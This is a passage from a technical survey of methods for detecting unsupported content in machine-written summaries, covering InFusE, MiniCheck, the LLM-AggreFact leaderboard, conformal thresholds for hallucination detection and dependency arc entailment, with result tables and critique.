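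Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, estimated how common fusion is by matching words between summaries and sources. Depending on the dataset, 18% to 48% of summary sentences drew on more than one source sentence. In at least half of those cases, the source sentences did not fit within a window of five consecutive sentences. Larger fixed pieces, such as paragraphs, would therefore still miss much of the evidence.

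Their detector, InFusE, builds a separate premise for each summary sentence:

1. An NLI model scores every source sentence against the summary sentence in both directions, and InFusE ranks the source sentences by the sum of the two entailment scores.
2. Starting with the highest-ranked sentence, InFusE adds source sentences to the premise one at a time and runs the NLI model again after each addition.
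3. It stops when the probability of the neutral label no longer falls, and uses the entailment probability for the premise it has built.

The reverse direction helps find evidence for fused sentences. In one of the paper's examples, the source sentence is "We will be making no appeal", and the summary says that the rugby club Wigan Warriors will not appeal against an eight-game ban given to Ben Flower. The source sentence lacks most of these details, so its forward score is only 0.004. But the summary sentence implies the shorter source sentence, and the reverse score is 0.93.

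Because the stopping rule uses the neutral label instead of the entailment label, the premise can include source sentences that contradict the sentence being checked as well as ones that support it. The rule can stop too early, since a source sentence that adds nothing by itself may be useful when combined with the next one. On average, InFusE used 1.8 source sentences for CNN/DailyMail, 2.7 for XSum and 4.9 for scientific papers.

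Zhang and colleagues compared InFusE with three other ways of choosing a premise, using the same NLI model, which had trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC. Besides news, they tested summaries of scientific papers, government reports, meetings and sets of news articles. These are the AUC scores for four of the seven tasks and the average for all seven:

| Premise for each summary sentence | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Scientific papers | Meetings | Average of seven tasks |
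|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Best single sentence (simple SummaC) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Five selected sentences | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Variable number (InFusE) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The single-sentence premise does worst on XSum, where articles are short and summaries rephrase heavily, so the whole source is manageable and useful. The comparison exaggerates how poorly the whole-source method does on longer sources. When a source was too long for the NLI model, Zhang and colleagues split it into chunks and averaged the chunks' scores, so a sentence fully supported by one chunk of ten would score low. InFusE has the best average, but it leads simple SummaC by only 0.02 and is barely better than guessing on meetings.

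Zhang and colleagues also tried splitting summary sentences into shorter ones. According to one summary of a BBC article, Lufthansa had launched a new legal challenge against a pilots' strike, which could lead to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. The article supports the legal challenge but not the number of flights. No single source sentence scored well for the full summary sentence. After they split it in two, the supported part scored far higher than the unsupported part. Over all seven tasks, however, splitting raised InFusE's average AUC by only 0.002.

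### Shared words and longer premises

Choosing a better premise doesn't help if the verifier's scores depend on shared wording rather than on whether the premise supports the sentence. Zhang and colleagues looked at unsupported sentences from summaries of scientific papers and government reports and compared their entailment scores with the proportion of word pairs each sentence shared with the premise. Sentences with little overlap mostly got low scores, as they should, but a large group with high overlap got scores near 1.

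One of these sentences came from a summary of a government report about memorials. According to the report, some memorials are on federal land without federal funding, while others are on nonfederal land and receive federal assistance. The summary swapped the two kinds of land. Nearly every word of the sentence was in the source, and InFusE scored it close to 1. Falke and colleagues suspected the same weakness when all five of their models accepted a home "built for inspection". Intrinsic errors are especially likely to be missed this way because they reuse words from the source.

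When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the premise from one source sentence to ten, adding the best matches first, the average entailment score of unsupported summary sentences rose, even though none of the added sentences supported them. A detector that uses a longer premise to handle summary sentences that fuse several source sentences is therefore more likely to approve errors.

A single-sentence premise avoids this bias but has a related problem with long sources. Each extra source sentence adds a row to the SummaC matrix, which can raise a column's maximum but never lower it, so more sentences mean more opportunities for the NLI model to produce a high score by mistake.

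### Training a verifier to combine evidence

If fusion requires long premises and NLI models misjudge them, the other option is to train a better verifier. AlignScore (2023) is a RoBERTa model with 355 million parameters, trained on 4.7 million examples from several language tasks. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes it as a holistic metric built on a "unified alignment function", meaning that one model scores how well any text agrees with another.

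In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) used far fewer examples but designed them for this problem. MiniCheck takes one output sentence as the hypothesis and a whole document as the premise, so it splits the output but not the source. In one of their examples, a sentence summarising an interview about airlines says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview disagreed only about labour and said "Weather, I understand". A verifier has to separate the claims about weather and labour, then compare the remarks of two speakers.

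Ordinary NLI collections contain few cases like this, so Tang and colleagues had language models write them. The steps below use a claim about Ann Reed:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into simple facts, one of which might be "Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan on Monday".
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan the day before the council vote" and "The council voted on Tuesday".
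3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes the content of all these sentences. The document and the claim form a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes a second document that omits one of the sentences, for instance the date of the vote. If a further GPT-4 check finds that the remaining information no longer supports the fact, the new document and the claim form an unsupported example.

They also combined the facts into smaller claims. The second document still supports claims that leave out the Monday fact, but not those that include it. The same claim can therefore have different labels for two similar documents, so counting shared words helps the verifier less.

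A second method starts from human-written documents, which are more realistic. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence. A program then deletes the passage's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary each shortened passage still supports.

The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from Adversarial NLI, the collection of examples that people wrote to fool NLI models, and trained Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million parameters. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, which at first combined ten datasets, with the same threshold for all of them:

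| Verifier | Average balanced accuracy, 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 74.7% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% |
| SummaC, simple | 67.9% |
| SummaC, histogram | 62.1% |
| Flan-T5 trained only on Adversarial NLI | 61.4% |

The last row is the best evidence that the new data mattered. The same base model scored 13 points lower than MiniCheck when trained on 163,000 ordinary examples, over four times as many examples as MiniCheck had. Training AlignScore further on just the 14,000 synthetic examples also raised its score, from 70.4% to 72.7%.

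SummaC's histogram version did best on SummaC's own benchmark but scored well below the simple version here. The fixed threshold may be part of the reason, but Zhang and colleagues also found that the histogram version had a lower AUC (0.61 against 0.64), which does not depend on a threshold. The histogram version's trained layer probably learned patterns specific to FactCC's examples or to news summaries.

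MiniCheck receives each sentence without the rest of the output, so the referent of a pronoun may be missing. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite sentences to include the missing context. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in the seven datasets where it applied, but MiniCheck's average fell slightly, to 74.1%, and GPT-4's stayed the same. They suggest that verifiers can often infer the context because the document is about the same subject. They still expect rewriting to help with finding the right documents and with more complex outputs.

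### LLM-AggreFact in 2026

Small specialised verifiers led LLM-AggreFact for a time. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports an average of 77.4% for a later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters and describes it as top of the leaderboard, but it has since been overtaken. As of 15 November 2026, *GauntletScore* lists five published systems with averages between 78.5% and 79.5%. All five are "decision models", which answer a question with a probability and write no text. The highest, at 79.45%, is nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs. GauntletScore itself, a commercial system that combines three models, reports 79.51%. The uncertainty interval around GauntletScore's result is about two points wide, so the order of the top systems is uncertain.

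These averages overstate progress since 2024. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the maintainers added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, after the original paper, and current systems score close to 90% on it. On the original ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, less than four points above the original MiniCheck, which is about 35 times smaller.

In the CNN/DailyMail part of the benchmark, each claim to be checked is a summary of several sentences. The original MiniCheck scored 69.9% on this part, higher than any of the six published systems with the best averages, which scored between 63.9% and 67.8%. GauntletScore, which checks these summaries one sentence at a time, scored 76.5% and caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries. One of its component models, given each summary whole, scored 67.1% and caught 21.

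Splitting the summaries into sentences explains only part of that gain, because GauntletScore also combines several models. AI agents examined 15 summaries that GauntletScore judged correctly and the component model did not, and they attributed eight of those correct judgments to reading one sentence at a time. The gap was smaller for a stronger component, a general-purpose frontier model. On a sample of the summaries, it scored 75.0% when reading them whole, and GauntletScore scored 77.1%. The full set has only 57 unsupported summaries, so these figures are imprecise, but they fit the pattern in Laban and colleagues' experiment, where splitting helped weaker verifiers most.

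A good average on LLM-AggreFact may not carry over to other tasks. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that checks peer reviews by testing the premises of each comment with the decision model Jev. Replacing Jev with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck lowered the AUC from 0.63 to 0.54. Some of the loss arose because MiniCheck tests every premise against the paper under review, including premises about general knowledge. When Jev checked the general-knowledge premises instead, the AUC was still only 0.57.

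Verifiers with nearly the same balanced accuracy can also make different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra's was 73.8%, but Jev approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra approved 14.1%. Someone who needs to catch nearly all hallucinations would prefer GPT-6 Astra, although it costs 187 times as much per claim.

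### Requiring a detector to catch 95% of hallucinations

A user can also fix the catch rate in advance and see how many false alarms result. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) did this for answers written from retrieved documents, using conformal prediction. This method scores a set of known hallucinations and sets the threshold to flag about 95% of them. If new hallucinations resemble the known ones, the detector will miss only about 5% of them, even if the scores don't separate hallucinations from supported answers well. In that case, however, it will also flag many supported answers.

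The NLI score in this study cuts the answer into sentences but leaves each retrieved document whole. For an answer with sentences *r*ⱼ and documents *d*, it is

1 − minⱼ maxᵈ *N*(*d*, *r*ⱼ)

Each sentence gets the entailment probability from the document that best supports it, and the least supported sentence determines the answer's entailment score. Sinha reports this score separately only for HaluEval, a collection of correct answers and hallucinated answers from ChatGPT. For the other datasets, Sinha reports only a combined score, which averages the entailment score with a measure of similarity in meaning and a measure of how many words in the answer have a close match in the documents.

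| Answers | Detector | Hallucinations caught | Supported answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with swapped-in wrong answers | Combined score | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Sentence-level NLI score | 94.2% | 100% |
| HaluEval | Two NLI models together | 93.2% | 57% |
| HaluEval | GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67.0% | 7% |
| RAGTruth | Combined score | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio (biographies by GPT-3) | Combined score | 96.5% | 50% |

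At this catch rate, the sentence-level NLI score did slightly worse on HaluEval than flagging 94% of answers at random, which would have caught as many hallucinations with slightly fewer false alarms. The combined score still flagged 90% of the supported answers when the target was lowered to 80%. The perfect result on swapped answers shows that artificial errors can be misleading, because an answer to a different question is easy to recognise.

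The RAGTruth figure comes from only 65 supported answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from 77% to 95%. The WikiBio figure is even less precise, because about 92% of the 238 biographies contained hallucinations, which left very few supported ones to test.

Sinha's conclusion that measures of similarity are insufficient for realistic hallucinations is too broad where it covers NLI. The verifier was BART trained on MultiNLI, and it received whole documents as premises, a combination that had already done badly in Laban and colleagues' experiment. The shortcut biases would worsen the results, because a threshold low enough to catch errors that the verifier scores as strongly supported will also flag most supported answers. Using two NLI models together cut false alarms to 57%, and Sinha tested neither MiniCheck nor AlignScore.

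GPT-4o-mini's 7% false-alarm rate is also not directly comparable, because the model caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that the similarity-based detector would still flag about 78% of supported answers at that lower catch rate, so GPT-4o-mini was clearly better. But GPT-4o-mini's false-alarm rate at a 95% catch rate is unknown, because it answered with a single word instead of a score and so had no threshold to adjust.

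## Checking each grammatical relation: dependency arc entailment

A sentence-level detector can reject "Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan on Tuesday", but its score doesn't show that the day is wrong. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) locate errors inside a sentence by judging each dependency arc of the output separately. They call this task dependency arc entailment (DAE), and the name is also used for the model they trained to do it.

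They preferred dependency arcs to richer representations of meaning mainly because accurate parsers already existed. Checking arcs also doesn't require generating questions about the output and comparing answers, as some other detectors do. And a parser can produce arcs while a model is still writing a sentence, so the model could in principle check its text as it goes. But dependency arcs may not be the most accurate choice. *FactGraph* (2022) compared three kinds of graph within one detector and got the best results from Abstract Meaning Representation, which links concepts instead of words. Dependency graphs came last, slightly behind graphs built from short relations extracted from the text.

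### What counts as an entailed arc

The source entails an arc if it entails the semantic relationship the arc implies between its head and its dependent. DAE merges NLI's neutral and contradiction labels, as most detectors do, so an arc is either "entailed" or "non-entailed".

Many arcs have more to do with grammar than with meaning. Goyal and Durrett leave out eight types, both in training and when they score a sentence:

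| Label | What the arc attaches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| punct | A punctuation mark | praised → full stop |
| det | A determiner | plan → the |
| case | A preposition or possessive ending | Tuesday → on |
| aux | An auxiliary verb | praised → has |
| auxpass | The auxiliary of a passive verb | praised → was |
| cop | A form of "be" before a description | mayor → is |
| mark | A word that introduces a subordinate clause | resigned → that |
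| dep | A word whose role the parser could not determine | |

Most of these omissions lose little information. The parser produces "enhanced" dependencies, which copy a preposition into the label of a neighbouring arc, so the arc from "praised" to "Tuesday" already includes "on". The label of a subject arc also shows whether the verb is passive. But in "Reed may resign", "may" is connected to "resign" only by an excluded arc. The only arc left to check runs from "resign" to "Reed", and the model has to take "may" into account when judging it.

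The sentence about Reed and Tuesday has nine arcs. Three lead to "on", the possessive ending and the full stop. The six left to check are the subject, object, possessor and time arcs from before, and the two that attach the first names to the surnames.

### Giving the output the benefit of the doubt

A reader has to work out which things in the source the output's words refer to before judging whether the source supports a relationship. Goyal and Durrett assume that events and actors in the source and the output correspond unless there is direct evidence that they don't.

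In their example, the source mentions a military takeover and the output mentions a military coup. The arc under test links "coup" to "military". The source never mentions a coup, so the assumption is needed to treat the coup and the takeover as the same event. The source describes that event as military, so it entails the arc.

The assumption also means that a doubtful word can go unchecked. A military takeover isn't always a coup, since a foreign army can take over a country too. But no arc tests the noun "coup" by itself, so once the reader has matched it to the takeover, they check only whether the event was military.

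NLI annotators faced the same problem earlier. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) discusses two sentences about a boat that sank, one set in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. They contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. Annotators who never assume that two sentences describe the same event will find contradictions only between sweeping general statements, but if they always assume it, even unrelated sentences count as contradictions, such as one about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court and "I had a sandwich for lunch today".

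Bowman and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using photo captions. Workers saw a caption and wrote other captions for the same photo, so both texts described one scene. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes the MultiNLI collection, which was built without photos. Its creators expected more disagreement, but after some piloting their annotators agreed about as often as those who labelled the captions.

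Goyal and Durrett's rule falls between the two fixed policies, but they don't specify what counts as direct evidence that two events differ. This affects how precisely a checker can locate an error. Suppose the source reads "The military takeover began on Thursday" and the output reads "The military coup began on Friday". A reader who treats these as one event will reject only the arc to "Friday". One who takes the different day as evidence of a second event will also reject the arc from "coup" to "military", because the source contains nothing about a coup on Friday.

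The assumption that the two texts share a context is usually safe for a summary of a single article, because the summary is supposed to describe that article's events. It is riskier when the source comes from a search engine, because the document may be about something else. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, tested this with 1,143 pairs of a claim and a Wikipedia sentence, taken from pages other than the one that bears on the claim. They trained the language model T5 on five NLI datasets, most of which make this assumption. Only 26% of T5's "entailment" verdicts were correct, compared with 57% of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's.

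These figures exaggerate the error rate in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues included only pairs that another NLI model had labelled entailment or contradiction. They also tested verifiers of whole claims rather than arcs, but an arc detector that assumes correspondence by design is likely to have the same weakness. *PropSegmEnt* (2022), a collection of entailment labels for parts of sentences, avoids this assumption by having human raters read the documents to decide whether both texts are about the same people and events.

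### Why a supported sentence should have only supported arcs

According to Goyal and Durrett, if the source entails a sentence in the usual NLI sense, it must also entail every arc in the sentence. The reason is easiest to see in neo-Davidsonian logic, the notation behind the question-answer pairs of Cattan and colleagues. This notation treats the verb as an event and turns each participant or circumstance into a separate statement about it. Leaving aside the owner of the plan, "Ann Reed praised the plan on Monday" becomes

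∃*e* (Praising(*e*) ∧ Agent(*e*, Reed) ∧ Theme(*e*, plan) ∧ Time(*e*, Monday))

In words, there was an event *e*, it was an act of praising, Reed did it, the plan received it, and it happened on Monday. The symbol ∧ means "and". A source that entails statements joined by "and" entails each of them, so if even one arc is not entailed, the source does not fully support the sentence. This holds for plain assertions like the one above, but negation and quantifiers complicate it.

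A source can support every arc in a sentence without supporting the sentence itself. For example, in the source where Reed praises Bo Lind's plan and Moss criticises Dee Park's, the output "Ann Reed praised Dee Park's plan" is wrong. Reed did praise a plan and Dee Park does have one, so each arc is true of something in the source, but Reed didn't praise the plan that is Dee Park's. An arc checker can catch the error only if it judges the arc from "praised" to "plan" as a claim about this particular plan rather than any plan. Goyal and Durrett describe arcs as units that a reader can interpret in isolation, which suggests any plan, but their model takes the whole sentence as input.

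### From two texts to a score for each arc

Let *x* be the source, *h* the output and *d*(*h*) the set of arcs in the output that remain after the exclusions. Each arc *a* has a head word *a*ₕ, a dependent *a*꜀ (the "child") and a label *a*ₗ. The model works as follows:

1. It joins the source and the output into one sequence and passes it to a pretrained encoder, *E*. Goyal and Durrett tried BERT and a similar model called ELECTRA, each with 110 million parameters. The encoder computes a vector of 768 numbers for every word piece, and each vector depends on all the words in both texts.
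2. For each arc, it takes the vectors of the head and the dependent and adds a vector for the label. The label's vector is the same wherever the label occurs. Placed end to end, the three vectors form a single vector of 2,304 numbers:

   **r**ₐ = [*E*(*x*; *h*) at *a*ₕ ; *E*(*x*; *h*) at *a*꜀ ; *E*(*a*ₗ)]

3. A learned matrix *W* turns this vector into two scores, one for "entailed" and one for "non-entailed". The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

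   *p*(*y* | *a*; *x*) = softmax(*W***r**ₐ)

4. The score of the whole output is the average probability of "entailed" over its arcs. With *F*ₐ(*a*, *x*) for that probability and |*d*(*h*)| for the number of arcs,

   *F*(*h*, *x*) = (1/|*d*(*h*)|) × Σ *F*ₐ(*a*, *x*)

Suppose the model gives five of the six arcs in the Reed sentence a probability of 0.98 and the arc to "Tuesday" 0.10. The average is 0.83, a fairly good score for a sentence with a plain error. Goyal and Durrett define an output as unfactual if even one arc is not entailed, so the minimum, 0.10, would be the more natural score. However, they found the minimum very unstable in their experiments.

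The encoder runs only once for each pair of texts, however many arcs there are, so checking arcs takes less computation than running a separate verifier on every claim. The shared encoding also makes the model's predictions less independent than one would expect from the description of arcs as separate units. When the output is "Ann Reed praised Dee Park's plan", the vector for "plan" can reflect both the words "Dee Park's" and the source, so the model has the information it needs to reject the arc from "praised" to "plan", although it may not use it.

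The source and output together could fill at most 128 word pieces. That was enough for Goyal and Durrett's training data and both of their ranking tests, which use a single sentence as the source. The 2020 results therefore do not show how well the model handles a whole article, where sentence-level NLI models had trouble.

### Labelling arcs automatically

Training this model requires labeled arcs. Goyal and Durrett generated the labels from paraphrases instead of asking people to label arcs on a large scale. They argue that entailment is partly subjective, that an arc may have no clear answer if the output has changed too much of the context, and that annotators would need to understand the grammatical labels.

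Goyal and Durrett started with ParaNMT-50M, a large collection of sentence pairs with roughly the same meaning, produced by machine translation. They took 20,000 pairs and had a paraphrasing model write ten new versions of each input sentence using beam search, which keeps several probable candidates as it generates and ranks them at the end. They assume the top-ranked version is more likely to be correct and the lowest-ranked versions are more likely to contain errors.

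Let *x* now be the input sentence, *h*\* the paraphrase from the collection (the "gold" paraphrase), and *h*₁ the model's top-ranked version. An arc *a* in one of the three lowest-ranked versions gets the label

- *entailed* if *a* is in *d*(*x*) or *d*(*h*\*);
- no label if *a* is in *d*(*h*₁) but in neither *d*(*x*) nor *d*(*h*\*);
- *non-entailed* otherwise.

The training set also includes the gold paraphrases and the top-ranked versions. Every arc in a gold paraphrase is labelled as entailed. In the top-ranked versions, only the arcs shared with the input or the gold paraphrase are labelled, and training ignores the rest.

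For example, suppose the sentences are these:

- **Input:** Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan on Monday.
- **Gold paraphrase:** On Monday, Ann Reed commended Bo Lind's plan.
- **Top-ranked version:** Ann Reed applauded Bo Lind's plan on Monday.
- **Low-ranked version:** Bo Lind applauded Ann Reed's plan on Monday.

The low-ranked version exchanges the two people, and its arcs get these labels:

| Arc in the low-ranked version | Where else it occurs | Label |
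|---|---|---|
| Lind → Bo (first name) | Input, gold and top-ranked | Entailed |
| Reed → Ann (first name) | Input, gold and top-ranked | Entailed |
| applauded → plan (object) | Top-ranked only | None |
| applauded → Monday (time) | Top-ranked only | None |
| applauded → Lind (subject) | Nowhere | Non-entailed |
| plan → Reed (possessor) | Nowhere | Non-entailed |

The two arcs labeled negative are exactly the ones changed by the swap. Leaving some arcs unlabeled is useful here because "applauded" is a good synonym for "praised", and the arcs from "applauded" to "plan" and "Monday" would otherwise have counted as errors.

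The rule fails when a good synonym appears only in a low-ranked version. If that version were "Ann Reed hailed Bo Lind's plan on Monday", the rule would wrongly label all three arcs from "hailed" as non-entailed. The rule can also wrongly label arcs as entailed. If the input is "Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan and Cal Moss criticised Dee Park's plan", the rule labels every arc in "Ann Reed praised Dee Park's plan" as entailed because each one also occurs in the input.

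Goyal and Durrett checked the rule by labelling the arcs of 100 sentence pairs themselves, 20 with gold paraphrases and 80 with generated ones. Their labels matched the automatic ones 82% of the time. The arcs that the rule wrongly marked as non-entailed often involved synonyms, or pronouns that the paraphrase had replaced or moved. Those it wrongly marked as entailed were mostly exact copies of arcs from the input, used in the wrong context.

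They regard 82% as high quality, which is reasonable for labels that cost nothing to make. But nearly one label in five is wrong by their own standard, and the mistakes are systematic, so a model trained on these labels may learn to treat new words as unsupported and copied arcs as supported.

Paraphrases also provide a narrower kind of entailment than the definition allows, because a paraphrase and its original entail each other, whereas ordinary entailment can run in one direction only. Goyal and Durrett give the example of a sentence about a visit to Iraq by the Australian Prime Minister, John Howard, which entails "Howard is a political representative of Australia" but is not a paraphrase of it. Such generalisations would seldom appear in the training data as positive examples. Goyal and Durrett argue that the narrower relation is closer to what a summary should contain. That may be true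 of news summaries that stay close to the original wording, but a summary can also legitimately replace a list of names with "several ministers", and a model trained on paraphrases has had few positive examples of this kind.

### Accuracy on single arcs

The procedure produced 100,000 training sentence pairs with 520,000 labelled arcs, and a separate test set with 22,000 arcs. About 70% of the labels are "entailed". Goyal and Durrett compared their models with a program that labels every arc "entailed" and with exact matching, which accepts an arc only if the source contains an arc with the same head, dependent and label.

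| Method | Accuracy on test arcs |
|---|---|
| Always "entailed" | 72.7% |
| Exact matching | 74.2% |
| DAE with BERT | 86.9% |
| DAE with ELECTRA | 88.4% |

Exact matching barely beats always giving the same answer because it rejects every arc containing a new word, even when that word is a correct synonym. It never accepts an arc labelled as not entailed on this test, because the labelling rule marks every arc that occurs in the source as entailed.

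Plain accuracy is misleading when so many arcs are entailed. Goyal and Durrett don't report balanced accuracy, but they do report F1, which combines the share of entailed arcs that a model finds with the share of its "entailed" verdicts that are right. Together, the accuracy and F1 imply that the ELECTRA-based DAE model accepts about 93% of entailed arcs but also wrongly accepts about a quarter of non-entailed ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore about 85%, compared with about 82% for exact matching, so its lead is about three points rather than the 14 in plain accuracy. This comparison unfairly favors exact matching, because the labels themselves depend on matching.

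The accuracy figure is uncertain because the labels are imperfect. If 18% of the test labels are wrong, as in the manual sample, a model that agrees with 88.4% of them could be right on about 70% to 94% of the arcs. It would be right on about 70% if it repeated all the rule's mistakes and added its own, and on about 94% if every disagreement with the rule were a correction.

Goyal and Durrett also tried other ways to create training data. In one, a program swaps words of the same part of speech within a sentence and labels the changed arcs as non-entailed. For synonym data, they selected gold paraphrases that differ from the input by only a few words and labelled every arc as entailed. For invented content, they deleted a stretch of words from a sentence and used the shortened sentence as the source and the full one as the output, so that the arcs missing from the source became examples of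 additions. They also paired different sentences with many words in common and labelled all the arcs of one as non-entailed. The table gives accuracy on test arcs of each kind:

| Training data | Swapped words | Paraphrases | Synonyms | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 98.5% | 71.6% | 29.6% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrases | 90.2% | 88.4% | 82.9% | 74.8% |
| Paraphrases and synonyms | 90.5% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 73.9% |
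| Paraphrases, synonyms and invented content | 92.4% | 87.8% | 96.9% | 97.6% |

A model trained only on swapped words does almost perfectly on new swaps but rejects 70% of synonyms. In its training data, every changed arc was an error. FactCC's training data relied on similar swaps but also included back-translated paraphrases as positive examples.

Every arc in the synonym test is entailed and every arc in the invented-content test is non-entailed, so a model could score 100% in either of the last two columns by always giving the same answer. The model in the last row does well in both, which no constant answer could do, so it has learned to tell the two kinds of arc apart. Goyal and Durrett used the model in the third row for all their later experiments. It had no special training on invented content and missed about a quarter of it in the invented-content test.

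### Ranking summaries and paraphrases

To test whether their arc classifier's scores help to reject bad sentences, Goyal and Durrett first tried it on Falke and colleagues' 373 triples, where a method has to score the correct summary sentence above the incorrect one.

| Method | Triples ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| QAGS (compares answers to generated questions) | 72.1% |
| BERT trained on MultiNLI | 72.3% |
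| Share of output arcs that occur in the source | 74.8% |
| RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI | 78.3% |
| ELECTRA trained on MultiNLI | 82.0% |
| DAE with ELECTRA | 83.6% |
| Crowd workers | 83.9% |

The DAE model has the highest score of any automatic method here, but its lead over the ELECTRA model trained on MultiNLI is only six triples out of 373, too few to show that one is better. Changing the encoder makes a much bigger difference, with ELECTRA scoring almost ten points higher than BERT after the same MultiNLI training. Mishra and colleagues' RACE model, from the same year, scored 86.6%, higher than any method in the table.

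Counting the arcs a summary shares with its source beats both BERT and QAGS without any training on entailment. The sources are CNN/DailyMail sentences, and their summaries reuse much of the wording, so a new arc often means that the summariser has joined the wrong words. Some of the DAE model's success probably comes from the same cue, which would be less reliable on XSum, where correct summaries use many new words.

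The comparison also depends on which checkpoint, or version saved during training, Goyal and Durrett reported for each model. They picked the one with the highest accuracy on the model's own task, which is MultiNLI for the NLI model and arc classification for DAE. As training went on, the NLI model kept improving on MultiNLI while its performance on the triples rose and fell. Its best checkpoint on the triples beat DAE's best, but the table reports the NLI checkpoint with the highest MultiNLI accuracy, which was a different one.

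ELECTRA trained on ordinary NLI data can rank these summaries at least as well as the DAE model does, so the table is no evidence that sentences are too coarse a unit for ranking. But a user without labelled summaries can't identify the good checkpoint. The DAE model performed more steadily on the triples, which makes it the safer choice in practice. Goyal and Durrett conclude that general entailment is a fundamentally different problem from detecting factual errors. The unstable scores fit that view, though they could also come from the small test set and the particular training settings.

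For the paraphrase test, Goyal and Durrett generated ten paraphrases for each of 100 sentences, labelled them by hand, and drew one correct and one incorrect paraphrase per sentence. The DAE model and the ELECTRA model trained on MultiNLI both chose the correct one 79.0% of the time.

DAE did not win this test, even though it had trained on paraphrases. The test paraphrases came from the same generator as its training data, where DAE had learned from the labelling rule to accept arcs that occur in the input and reject ones that don't. It therefore gives low scores to correct paraphrases with many new words and high scores to incorrect ones that rearrange the original words. Goyal and Durrett found this bias in the results and describe the test as somewhat adversarial for their model.

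### Arcs and sentences with the same amount of training data

The models in the ranking tests differ in both their training data and the unit they check. Goyal and Durrett therefore also compared an arc model and a sentence model trained on matched data, once from ParaNMT and once from MultiNLI.

| Origin of training data | Unit | Summary triples | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaNMT | Sentence | 73.9% | 58.0% |
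| ParaNMT | Arc | 83.6% | 79.0% |
| MultiNLI | Sentence | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| MultiNLI | Arc | 78.5% | 79.0% |

The arc models lead by about ten points on the summaries and by 15 to 21 points on the paraphrases. The differences are large, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the unit being checked.

ParaNMT has no incorrect sentences, so Goyal and Durrett had to make the sentence model's negative examples from the arc model's data. They used the gold paraphrases and exact copies of the input as positive examples, and the three lowest-ranked generated paraphrases as negative ones. A low-ranked paraphrase with one wrong arc gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout, and a correct one is mislabelled. Arc labels lose much less information, since the correct parts of a bad sentence can still be labelled as entailed.

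The sentence model could also do well in training by learning to distinguish machine-written sentences from gold paraphrases without checking their meaning. That wouldn't help in the tests, where a machine wrote both candidates. This would explain why the sentence model scored only 58% on paraphrases, close to guessing. The ParaNMT comparison is good evidence that models learn more from noisy generated text with arc labels than with sentence labels, but it doesn't show that an arc model would beat a sentence model trained on reliable labels.

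People assigned the sentence labels in MultiNLI, so that objection doesn't apply to the other comparison. Goyal and Durrett trained each model on 42,000 examples. The sentence model used ordinary MultiNLI pairs. For the arc model, they took 10,000 entailed pairs, generated paraphrases from them, and labelled the arcs with the same rule as before.

The sentence model and the arc model learned from the same number of examples, but the examples were of different kinds. The sentence model learned from sentences written by people, while the arc model learned from the output of a text generator, which is more like the test material. An example with labels on several arcs, about five per sentence pair in the main training set, also contains more information than an example with one label for the whole sentence.

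The sentence model's disadvantage also depends on the amount of training data. When ELECTRA was trained on all of MultiNLI instead of 42,000 pairs, it ordered 82.0% of the summary triples correctly, compared with 78.5% for the arc model trained on MultiNLI data. Arc labels seem most valuable when labelled sentences are scarce. Labelled sentences are plentiful for English NLI, but developers working in another language or a specialised field may not have them. They would still need a good parser and a paraphrasing model.

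### How well do arc scores locate errors?

The main advantage of checking arcs instead of sentences is that it locates errors, since the gain in ranking is small. Goyal and Durrett illustrate this with two summaries that wrongly combine a subject and an object. Their model gave the faulty arcs low scores, while the NLI model gave the whole sentence a high score because so many of its words matched the source. Sentence-level verifiers often miss such intrinsic errors for the same reason.

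The model also made mistakes in the examples. In one paraphrase, "changes" correctly replaces "variations", but the model scored the new arc as probably non-entailed. It gave an even lower score to a version that replaced "variations" with "latter", which makes no sense. Overall, Goyal and Durrett observed that the model was better at detecting invented content and swapped subjects and objects than at accepting synonyms. This is surprising because the model had scored 96.0% on the synonym test and 73.9% on invented content. It suggests that scores on artificial examples poorly predict how the model treats real output.

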